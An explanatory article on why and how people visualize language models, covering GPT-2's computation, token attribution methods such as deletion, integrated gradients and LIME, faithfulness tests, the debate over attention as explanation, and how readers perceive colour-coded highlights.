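# Purposes of Visualizing Language Models: Explaining Predictions, Understanding Models, Debugging, Communication and Education

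## What it means to visualize a language model, and why people do it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Computing these probabilities takes millions or billions of arithmetic steps, far too many for anyone to follow by reading the numbers. Visualizing a language model means turning some of those numbers, or a summary of them, into visible marks such as coloured words, bars, points on a plane, or lines between words.

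People were visualizing neural networks before today's language models existed. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, note that many researchers credit a 2014 study of image-recognition networks by Zeiler and Fergus with making the practice popular. Zeiler and Fergus projected what a network had learned back onto the pixels of an image. Their pictures gave insight into what each layer responded to and helped improve the network.

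Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Few people need to see inside a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because engineers understand the task well and have tested the machine in practice. But no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or define fairness completely enough for a programmer to encode it. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the specification left out. Most uses of language models are similarly hard to specify in full. When a question is exact, such as which of two models answers more of 500 questions correctly, counting the correct answers settles it and a visualization adds little.

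### From a prompt to the next token

GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, is still the standard example. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *Transformer Explainer*, a teaching website, around it because it is well known, runs quickly in a web browser and has an architecture similar to that of later models. That architecture, the transformer, is used in nearly all current language models. Their example phrase, "Data visualization empowers", is short enough to follow through the whole model.

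The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Here the tokens are "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts at most 1,024 tokens at once, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and adds information about the token's position.

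The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector already there, so each token has one vector that every layer updates. Researchers call the numbers at a given layer and token position activations.

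Attention runs in several units side by side, called heads, of which GPT-2 has twelve per layer. From the vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention weight a(i, j), which fixes how strongly position i draws on position j, is

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / 8) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / 8)

where the sum runs over all positions m from the start of the text up to i, and 8 is the square root of 64. Later positions contribute nothing, since the model has to predict them. The weights for one position add up to 1, and the head gives position i the average of the values v(j), weighted by a(i, j). At "powers", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "em" and so bring the two halves of the word together.

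After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a prediction. *VISIT* (2023), a study of information flow in such models, labels this vector hs. The model rescales it and multiplies it by a decoding matrix D to get one score for each of the 50,257 tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Before the softmax, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature. With three candidate tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, the top one has a probability of 67% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 0.5.

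Every one of these steps leaves something to draw.

| Step | Numbers in GPT-2 for this prompt | Common drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text | 4 tokens | Boxes or colours over the text |
| Token vectors | 4 × 768 = 3,072 | Scatter plot, after reduction to two dimensions |
| Attention | 144 heads × 10 weights = 1,440 | Lines between words, or a grid in which stronger colour means a larger weight |
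| Feed-forward parts | 12 layers × 4 tokens × 3,072 = 147,456 activations | Coloured text, line charts |
| Output | 50,257 probabilities | Bar chart of the likeliest tokens |

The number of values to display grows quickly with the length of the input and the size of the model. An input of 1,024 tokens gives GPT-2 about 75 million attention weights, and GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. A reply of 200 tokens is 200 separate predictions, so anyone who wants to show why the model wrote it must first decide which predictions to explain. No display shows everything, so the designer has to choose what to include, and the obvious criterion is what the viewer wants to do.

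### Five purposes and four design choices

In *Model Visualization*, a guest lecture at Stanford University in April 2023, Sherry Tongshuang Wu named five reasons to visualize a language model. One is to understand why the model made a particular prediction, for instance which token in the prompt mattered most. The others are to learn what the model has picked up in general, to find its errors (debugging), to convey an observation about it to other people, and to teach students or the general public how such models work.

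Wu then broke a visualization down into four choices. The goal is the reason for making it. The content is the data shown, such as attention weights, activations, the relation between inputs and outputs, or the architecture. The encoding is the rule that turns data into visible marks, such as those in a line chart, bar chart, scatter plot, graph of nodes and links, or colour laid over text. The context is whatever helps a viewer make sense of the marks, including annotations, accompanying text and sets of small charts on a common scale.

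The four-token prompt shows that the choices are separate. The goal might be to find which token did most to produce the model's next word. The content could be token scores, which estimate how much each input token influenced the output. Colour over the words would suit a quick glance, and bars would suit a viewer who needs exact amounts, but both would show the same scores. A legend and a sentence naming the predicted word would supply the context. A teacher with the same prompt would want different content, probably the sequence of steps, and might leave the scores out.

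Wu's scheme awkwardly groups aggregation (combining many values into one) and dimension reduction (reducing long vectors to two coordinates) with annotations under context. Both change the data before anything is drawn, and they can create patterns that the original numbers lack. In a lecture, Wu warns that cluster size means nothing in a plot made with t-SNE, a popular reduction method. Aggregation and dimension reduction belong with the choice of content, and viewers need to know about them.

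Debugging, one of the five reasons, is also missing from the four options listed under "goal" on the next slide. *Interactive Visualization*, a student's notes on the lecture (Nieto, 2023), lists the same four. Perhaps Wu thought that people looking for errors could use views made for the other purposes, since a single wrong answer calls for an explanation of one prediction and a recurring fault calls for a wider survey. Keeping debugging separate still makes sense, because someone looking for errors often does not know where they are and needs a display that helps find the cases before explaining them.

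Hohman and colleagues divide the purposes differently, into four: interpreting models, debugging and improving them, comparing and selecting them, and teaching. They put explaining single predictions and studying the whole model under one heading, and they have no heading for communication. Wu has no heading for comparison, which Hohman and colleagues distinguish from debugging. A developer choosing among several working models has nothing to repair, but wants to see how they differ, or how one model has changed during training. These comparisons require visualizations with common scales, which a display of a single model doesn't need.

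*Human-Computer Interaction and Visualization in Natural Language Generation Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews 78 papers and sorts them by whether people work on the data, the model, or the finished system. The system category includes interfaces that help a person steer a model while it writes. People use these interfaces to get better text and may have no interest in the model itself. Neither of the older lists includes this aim.

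Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, offer a reason to treat communication separately. They distinguish extracting an insight about a model from communicating it in terms the audience understands. Calculating token scores is extraction. The scores become an explanation when someone chooses which ones to show, draws them and tells people how to read the drawing. They observe that most research on language models deals only with extraction.

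The audience also matters. Hohman and colleagues describe three overlapping groups, ordered by how much they know about neural networks: developers who build models, users who apply existing ones, and non-experts. This ordering suits a survey that drew mostly on image networks and tools for engineers, but it fits poorly when a physician consults a language model about a patient. The physician may know nothing about neural networks yet be best able to judge whether the words highlighted in a medical record are the ones that should influence the model's output.

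### Local and global views

People easily confuse Wu's first two purposes, which differ in whether the view of the model is local or global. If f is the model and x is a prompt, then f(x) is the list of next-token probabilities. A local view supports a statement about f at one x, even when the evidence includes experiments with slightly altered prompts. A global view supports a statement about f over a distribution of inputs. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar points out that global methods often take the form of expected values, which are averages of some quantity over the data.

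A local statement describes the model's behavior on a single input, such as "In this prompt, deleting 'visualization' halves the probability of the word 'users'." A global statement describes behavior across many inputs, such as "Across English news articles, this head puts most of its weight on the preceding token." The same head may behave differently on computer code, so a global claim is incomplete unless it names its distribution of inputs.

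Under the definition above, a diagram that traces one prompt through every layer is local, no matter how much of the model's internals it shows. Calderon and Reichart, however, class the study of internal components as global, though they allow exceptions.

Averages can also hide patterns in a model's predictions. The LMU Munich lecture slides *Dimensions of Interpretability* include a model whose prediction varies with the hour of the day. On working days it peaks in the morning and evening, while on other days it peaks once, in the late morning. The curve averaged over all days hides this difference. Splitting the data into these two groups reveals both patterns, so nobody has to inspect hundreds of individual curves.

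This middle case, explaining a group of predictions, is common with language models, as when someone asks how a model handles prompts that contain a negation. Molnar describes two approaches in *Scope of Interpretability*, from an earlier edition of the same book. One can treat the group as the entire dataset and apply a global method, or explain each member separately and then list or combine the results. But if a word raises a probability by 0.4 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.4 in another, its average effect is zero, and a chart of averages would make an influential word look irrelevant. Engineers at Facebook used ActiVis, a system in Hohman and colleagues' survey, which showed single cases and subsets in one display so that users could check a group pattern against its members.

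According to Calderon and Reichart, whether people need local or global explanations depends on their role. Customers and patients want local explanations because they care about the decision that affects them. Physicians also want local explanations, while scientists and business managers mostly want global ones. Developers need local explanations to understand odd individual failures and global ones to improve a component of the model.

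Calderon and Reichart checked their account against published research by using a language model to filter 14,676 papers down to 2,009 relevant ones and label each. Over 90% of the labels were correct in a hand-checked sample of 100. Local methods made up 57.3% of the papers in language-processing research, 66.5% in healthcare and 25.0% in neuroscience, much as their account predicts. The social sciences fit less well, because Calderon and Reichart say that researchers there prefer global explanations, yet 57.7% of those papers used local ones, about the same share as in language processing. The figures show what researchers used, which may differ from what they needed. Calderon and Reichart attribute part of the pattern outside their field to the convenience of popular software packages.

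### Three ways to test an explanation

A visualization can have the right scope for its purpose and still not help the people who use it. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests of whether it helps by how close they come to actual use.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. If a display is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it and the researcher checks how well they do. If a system gives homework hints, the researcher measures how students perform on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much explanations written by people help at the same task. Such experiments give the strongest evidence but require the most resources, mainly experts' time.

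Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output. A preference shows that people like a display, whereas someone who can predict the output has probably learned something about the model. A recent example, *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), describes an online experiment in which two groups checked and corrected a model's answers, each with a different style of written reasoning. The researchers measured both the participants' performance and their opinions.

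Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions, instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once such experiments have validated the measure, but they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments with people would be unethical.

In research on language, the term has since changed meaning. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses it for how well an explanation reflects the model, which many researchers call faithfulness. A three-word explanation may misdescribe the model's computation, and an accurate one may run to thousands of numbers. According to the survey, faithfulness is especially hard to measure for token scores, and researchers in the field rarely run application-grounded tests.

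Few papers on explainable AI report any test with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI for terms that suggest human involvement in an evaluation. They found 253, of which 128 (0.7% of the total) reported some form of human study. A keyword search will miss studies that use other words, and some of the 18,254 papers may never have claimed to help human readers. But even if the search found only a fifth of the human studies, more than 95% of the papers would still lack one.

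Cost is one reason for the shortage, and Kenny and Amoukou (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried to lower it by using AI models as stand-ins for human participants. They designed measures based on the purpose of an explanation, such as improving a model, and tested fourteen AI models that accept both images and text. All fourteen trended in the right direction, and the OpenAI and Qwen models generally showed the closest alignment. Kenny and Amoukou present the method as a complement to user testing. A stand-in for testing visual displays is useful only if it makes the same mistakes people make when they look at a picture, which is a particular reason to keep human participants in those tests.

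## Showing which words drove one prediction

The most common visualization of a single prediction is a heat map over the prompt, in which stronger colour marks a larger token score. Different methods of computing the scores measure different things and sometimes rank the same words differently. Whether the most strongly coloured word drove the prediction, as viewers tend to assume, therefore depends on the method.

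### Deleting words one at a time

The most direct method deletes a token, runs the model again and records how much the probability of the original output falls. If x is the prompt and y the output, the score of token i is

s_i = p(y | x) − p(y | x without token i)

A positive score means the token raised the probability of y, and a negative score means the token lowered it. A prompt of n tokens takes n + 1 runs.

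Suppose a model judges whether reviews are positive, and one review reads "Nice cast, plot not bad". The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "positive" | Fall from the full review |
|---|---|---|
| Nice cast, plot not bad | 0.80 | |
| Cast, plot not bad | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Nice cast, plot bad | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Nice cast, plot not | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Nice cast, plot | 0.60 | 0.20 |

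So "not" scores 0.65, "bad" 0.30 and "nice" 0.10. A heat map of these scores would show "bad" as evidence for a positive review, three times as strong as "nice". The last row of the table suggests that the model handles "bad" correctly, since adding it when "not" is absent lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.15. Although the scores are calculated correctly, a viewer of the heat map might well conclude that the model mishandles the word.

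The single scores for "not" and "bad" add up to 0.95, yet deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.20. The difference is their interaction, the effect that the two words have together beyond their separate effects, which is 0.80 − 0.15 − 0.50 + 0.60 = 0.75. Starting from "Nice cast, plot", adding "not" alone changes the probability by −0.10 and adding "bad" alone changes it by −0.45. The interaction then adds 0.75 when both words are present. A display with one number per word cannot show this effect separately, because it belongs to the phrase as a whole.

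Deleting one word at a time can understate the importance of repeated words. If a review contains "superb" twice, deleting either copy may barely change the prediction, so both get scores near zero even though the model relied on the word.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Deletion is slow on long prompts. Gradient methods score every token with one run forward through the model and one calculation backward. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in a token's vector, showing how fast the output changes as that number changes. Wu explains it as the change in the output's probability for a given change in the token. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to and adds up the products:

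s_i = Σ_k e_ik × ∂F/∂e_ik

where F is the model's output and e_ik is the kth number in the vector of token i. In a linear model this would be exactly the fall in F if the vector shrank to zero. In a language model it is an extrapolation from the slope at a single point.

Gradient times input estimates an input's effect by extrapolating from the local slope, which can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A language model's output can flatten in the same way when the probability of its answer is already close to 1.

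Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IG_k = (x_k − x′_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_k dα

The model receives the baseline at α = 0, the real input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using all-zero vectors as the baseline. In the flat-spot example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, the full change in the output. A program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, then adds the results for all the numbers in a token's vector.

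The scores for the whole prompt add up to F(x) − F(x′), a convenient property called completeness. They therefore depend on the baseline x′, and a different baseline changes the total and can change the order of the words. The blended vectors on the path also don't correspond to any real text.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms, because they found no experiment that could tell a faulty scoring method from a faulty model. One axiom requires that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, which strengthens the case for it, but that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

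Attribution methods can satisfy reasonable axioms and still disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with both inputs starting at 0 and ending at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

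### LIME

LIME needs no access to the inside of a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier by fitting a much simpler model to its behaviour near one input. For text it works as follows:

1. The program makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. It runs the classifier f on every copy z and records the probability f(z).
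3. It gives each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It selects at most K words and fits a linear model g, which adds a fixed amount for each of them that is present. The fit minimizes the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over the copies.

The fixed amounts are the token scores. Wu illustrates the procedure with the sentence "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad". The classifier's predictions for versions of that sentence range from 98.7% negative to 74.5% positive, and the fit is used to identify which words explain the differences.

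LIME can rank the words of "Nice cast, plot not bad" differently from deletion. Assume that "nice" adds 0.10 whatever else is present, that LIME uses all eight combinations of "nice", "not" and "bad", and that each removed word halves a copy's weight. The fit then gives "not" 0.40, "nice" 0.10 and "bad" 0.05. Deletion put "bad" well ahead of "nice", but LIME puts it behind because it also counts the copies without "not", in which "bad" lowers the prediction. If every copy had equal weight, the score of "bad" would be −0.075. The choice of σ can therefore determine whether a heat map shows a word as helping or hurting.

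The linear model also fits poorly here. It predicts 0.27 for "Nice cast, plot", while the classifier gives 0.60. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user, which would be useful in any display of LIME scores.

| Method | What a score of 0.3 for a word means |
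|---|---|
| Deletion | Removing only this word lowers the output's probability by 0.3 |
| Gradient times input | The slope at this input, extended back to a zero vector, predicts a fall of 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | The word's share of the difference between this input and the baseline is 0.3 |
| LIME | In a linear fit to altered copies, the word's presence adds 0.3 |

### Scoring pairs and phrases

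One answer to the "not bad" problem is to score combinations of words. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), compares three kinds of explanation on the task of checking a claim against evidence. In her example, about the Rodney King riots, scores for single tokens might highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA" without showing how the claim and the evidence fit together. Scores for token pairs link words across the two texts, such as "USA" with "California". Scores for pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring words) link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which is the connection a person would need to check.

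Pair scores usually come from second-order gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to one token as another token changes. To get spans, researchers link the tokens in a network, use the pair scores as link strengths, and run an algorithm that finds tightly connected groups.

Sun tested the three kinds on two reasoning tasks and two models. Span pairs did best on most measures, including agreement with the words human annotators had marked. Single tokens did better on the measure of how much the model's confidence fell after the highlighted words were removed. Pairs are also harder to draw, because a text of 200 tokens has 19,900 token pairs. A display can show only the strongest few, probably as lines between phrases.

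### Testing scores by removing words

A heat map can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. Most tests of faithfulness remove words and measure how the output changes. The comprehensiveness test deletes the top-scored tokens, and a large fall in the probability of the original output counts in the method's favour. The sufficiency test keeps only those tokens, and a small fall counts in the method's favour. Many studies repeat the test, removing more tokens each time, and report the area under the resulting curve.

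One weakness of these tests is that a model that has rarely seen text like "Nice cast, plot" may change its output because the sentence is broken, regardless of what the missing words meant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls scores faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input and the model's training prepared it for inputs changed in that way. Most language models fail the second condition when a test deletes words at random.

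The tests also favour methods that resemble them. Deletion scores measure how the prediction changes when a word is removed, so they have an advantage in any test that removes words. Planting a known shortcut in a model avoids this circularity, because the researcher then knows which words should score highly, but it requires training a model for the purpose.

In 2024 Zhao and Shan proposed softer tests to reduce the damage to the text. Their sufficiency test keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its score, so a token with a score of 0.9 is usually kept, and otherwise replaces the vector with zeros. The test then measures how close the model's output stays to its original output.

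Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this design favors methods whose scores are higher on average, because they keep more of the text, and more text naturally preserves more of the output. On movie reviews, the test ranked random scores above integrated gradients, a respected method. The random scores kept about 80 words and earned 0.132 for sufficiency, while integrated gradients kept about 18 words and earned 0.089.

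Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, which preserves the words' ranking, and picks the power that brings the average score to a chosen value π. All methods then keep the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results. After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

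The corrected results are still not very encouraging. On the comprehensiveness version, random scores beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average for both models on that version, but not on the sufficiency version. In general, real methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the models need more context to do the task or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either way, people viewing a heat map usually look at the few strongest words, and these tests give little evidence that those words are the most important ones.

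### Attention weights as scores

Attention weights look like ready-made token scores because the model already computes them and they add up to 1, like shares of credit. Researchers often displayed them over text as explanations until Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

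They first compared how attention, gradients and deletion rank the words of a text. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On movie reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were around 0.1. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

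Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01. In one negative review, the model had attended to the word "waste". A substitute set of weights shifted the attention to "was" without changing the prediction. A heat map of either set therefore can't show that the model made its prediction because of the highlighted word.

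They suspect the cause is that the BiLSTM blends information from the whole review into the vector at "waste" before the attention layer acts, so a large weight there doesn't reflect that word alone. When they used a simpler network without this blending, the average τ with gradients on movie reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had made these separately for each text, detached from the layers that normally compute them, so no trained model had ever produced them. The existence of a second possible explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

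- They fixed all the attention weights to be equal. On news articles accuracy hardly changed (an F1 score of 0.960 instead of 0.964), so the model barely needed attention there and the dataset could not settle the dispute.
- They trained the same model from eight random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. On one set of medical records it varied so much that the substitute weights looked less remarkable.
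- They trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the weights could not move as far from the originals as in Jain and Wallace's experiment.
- They passed the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On movie reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere. On records of anaemia patients, however, the last kind did as well as the originals.

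The final test shows that trained attention usually marks words that are useful for the task. It doesn't show that those words drove the first model's prediction, since a different model is using them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should caution anyone looking to attention for the single faithful explanation.

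Today's transformers make the problem harder. Even GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and someone has to decide which to draw or how to combine them. Each layer also mixes information across positions, so an attention weight in a late layer points to a vector that already contains information from much of the preceding text. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention tracks the importance of these intermediate vectors better than that of the input words. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers rather than models that generate text.

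Huang and Chan's corrected tests cover two models that generate text. For sufficiency, attention from the last layer averaged 0.493 and 0.461, close to integrated gradients (0.504 and 0.458) and clearly better than random scores (0.427 and 0.365). For comprehensiveness, it was no better than random on one model and barely better on the other. Attention therefore carries some information about which words matter, but a raw attention map is weak evidence for why a model gave a particular answer.

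Some researchers now use attention as a first estimate that takes little compute. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores a token by how consistently it receives the strongest attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex methods, with 22% less graphics memory and 30% less delay. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to pick out the most important sentences in a court case, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes, which provides evidence that attention weights alone do not.

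### Explaining generated text

All these methods explain one prediction, but in a chatbot's reply each prediction also depends on the tokens already written. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 apples" and "She eats 2", and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" followed by "12 − 2 = 10". The second line depends heavily on the 12, which came from the prompt's first sentence. The usual approach, which scores each generated token against the prompt alone and adds up the results, would miss most of that sentence's influence because it passes through the model's first line.

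Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE to recover this indirect influence. It builds on any existing scoring method, such as deletion or integrated gradients, in four steps:

1. For each generated token, CAGE scores all earlier text, including the tokens that the model has already written.
2. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1.
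3. It treats the results as a graph whose links run from earlier to later text, and stores them in a matrix A.
4. It adds up the influence along every path from the prompt to the chosen output, by computing A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹. The term A² covers paths with one intermediate stop, A³ paths with two, and so on.

Suppose the final line about the apples draws 0.10 of its influence from the first sentence, 0.30 from the second and 0.60 from the line "3 × 4 = 12", which itself draws 0.90 from the first sentence and 0.10 from the second. If we count only direct influence, the second sentence looks three times as important as the first. If we also count indirect influence through "3 × 4 = 12", the first sentence gets 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.64 and the second gets 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.36, so the first looks more important.

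Walker and Ewetz call the result an attribution graph. Its points are pieces of text, while the points of a circuit graph are features inside the model. Their experiments use whole sentences, partly to save computation and partly because a graph of every token would be unreadable. Hiding the weakest links also makes the graph easier to follow.

They tested CAGE with five scoring methods on four small open models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They inserted irrelevant sentences into math word problems and measured coverage, the fraction of needed sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE beat the direct approach in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The paper's abstract presents the 40% as a gain in faithfulness, but it is a gain in coverage. With deletion scores on the smaller Qwen model, coverage rose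 from 0.191 to 0.442. On tests that removed the top-scored sentences one by one, CAGE did better in every comparison, with average gains of 11% to 16%.

The gains are consistent, but the best coverage on any model was only 0.635, so more than a third of the needed sentences still received too much or too little credit. The inserted sentences all read "Unrelated sentence", which is much easier to ignore than a misleading fact. Deletion scores also did better on the removal tests, as expected. On a set of questions about long passages, the direct approach with the larger Llama model had an area under the curve of 0.341 with deletion and 0.474 with integrated gradients, where lower is better.

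The method sets negative scores to zero, which hides any sentence that made the output less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative values made the calculation unstable, because the signs flip along the paths and the values can grow out of control. The method also requires influences to add up to 1, so the prompt ends up with all the credit, even when the answer came from facts the model learned in training.

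Sun examined that last situation. In one of her examples, a passage in the prompt supports the answer "Accra", while the model had learned "Havana". The model's answer shows which source it used, so a good explanation should highlight the passage only when the answer is "Accra". Across five models, gradient-based scores were poor guides to whether and where a model had used the text it was given. Sun's own method, built around particular attention heads, did better in most cases. All the methods she tested were sensitive to the length of the text and the position of the relevant passage. A standard heat map may therefore mislead someone who wants to know which of several documents an answer came from.

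### Models behind an interface

Many people can use a commercial model only through an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. They can't see the model's gradients or attention weights, and may not see the probabilities that deletion scores require. Replies also vary between attempts, so a different answer after changing a word may be due to chance.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by comparing whole sets of answers. Their method replaces one token with another that has a similar vector in a separate model. It collects many answers to both the original and altered prompts, then measures how similar the answers are in meaning. The token gets a score near zero if answers to the two prompts differ no more than answers to the same prompt do. The program averages over several replacements and computes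 a p-value, which indicates how easily chance alone could have produced the difference.

In one example from Rauba and colleagues, a user asks for legal advice, and the model's answers depend on a person's name that should be irrelevant. Their method can expose such a dependence without access to the model's internals. They support the method with examples and checks on its settings, but they don't compare it with other methods, arguing that no benchmark fits the task.

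These scores mean something different from deletion scores. If the closest neighbour of "not" is "never", swapping them leaves the meaning of "not bad" almost unchanged, so "not" may score near zero although deleting it would reverse the prediction. The method also takes a lot of computation. A prompt of 50 tokens with three neighbours each and 20 answers per version requires 3,020 answers. At the usual 5% significance threshold, two or three of those 50 tokens would look important by chance, so a heat map that colours every token with a p-value below the threshold needs a correction for the number of tests.

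## How readers interpret highlighted words

A viewer of a heat map has to estimate each token's score from its colour. Even when the scores describe the model accurately, the viewer can misjudge how large they are. A viewer who reads them correctly may still not know what the model would do with a slightly different text.

### Colour, length and position

In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill asked people to judge amounts drawn in different ways, and ranked the ways by how accurate the judgments were. According to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), position along a common axis came first, followed by position on separate axes, length, angle and area, with colour last. Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock later repeated the experiments with online participants, and the order largely held.

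The order changes with the kind of data. Wu presents a longer ranking, credited to Heer, of 13 encodings for three kinds of data. Part of it follows, with 1 as the best.

| Encoding | Amounts | Ordered grades | Unordered categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Area | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Lightness | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Saturation (how vivid a colour is) | 8 | 3 | 7 |
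| Hue (red, green, blue) | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Position is always the most effective way to show a value, but in running text it is already taken up by the order of the words. That usually leaves a choice between colouring the words and attaching a bar to each one. Wu argues that bars suit people who want exact numbers, but that most of the time people only care about rough relative importance. Colour ranks well above length for showing ordered values of this kind.

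Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, tested the encodings on 105 people, using single marks without axes or gridlines. When participants estimated one value on a scale from 0 to 100, their average scores correspond to typical errors of about 11 points for length, 15 for saturation and 21 for lightness. The older ranking therefore still holds for amounts, although Lee and colleagues note that the frame around each stimulus helped people more with length than with colour.

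Their results give less support to the idea that colour works well at a glance. In another task, participants saw 20 marks for a tenth of a second and said whether one was different. They did very well when the odd mark differed in hue. Detection was 13 percentage points lower when it differed in lightness, and also much lower when it differed in saturation. Heat maps over text mostly fade a single hue towards white, which changes lightness and saturation, the differences people are less likely to notice at a glance. A contrasting hue for the two or three top words would probably be easier to notice, but hue has no natural order, so it can't show which of those words scored highest.

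Lee and colleagues found that the smallest noticeable difference in saturation grows steadily as the colour gets stronger, and that differences in lightness are easiest to see near white. These results suggest that when highlights fade from strong to faint colour, readers have more trouble telling strongly highlighted words apart than faint ones, even though the strong ones are usually what they are looking for.

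The classic ranking also rests on a narrow task, estimating the ratio between two values. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed people two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second and asked them to redraw the values from memory. The ranking did not hold even for two values, and the number of values mattered about ten times as much as the encoding. People did worse with eight values than with four in every type of display. A 50-word prompt is far more than anyone can remember after one look, whatever the encoding.

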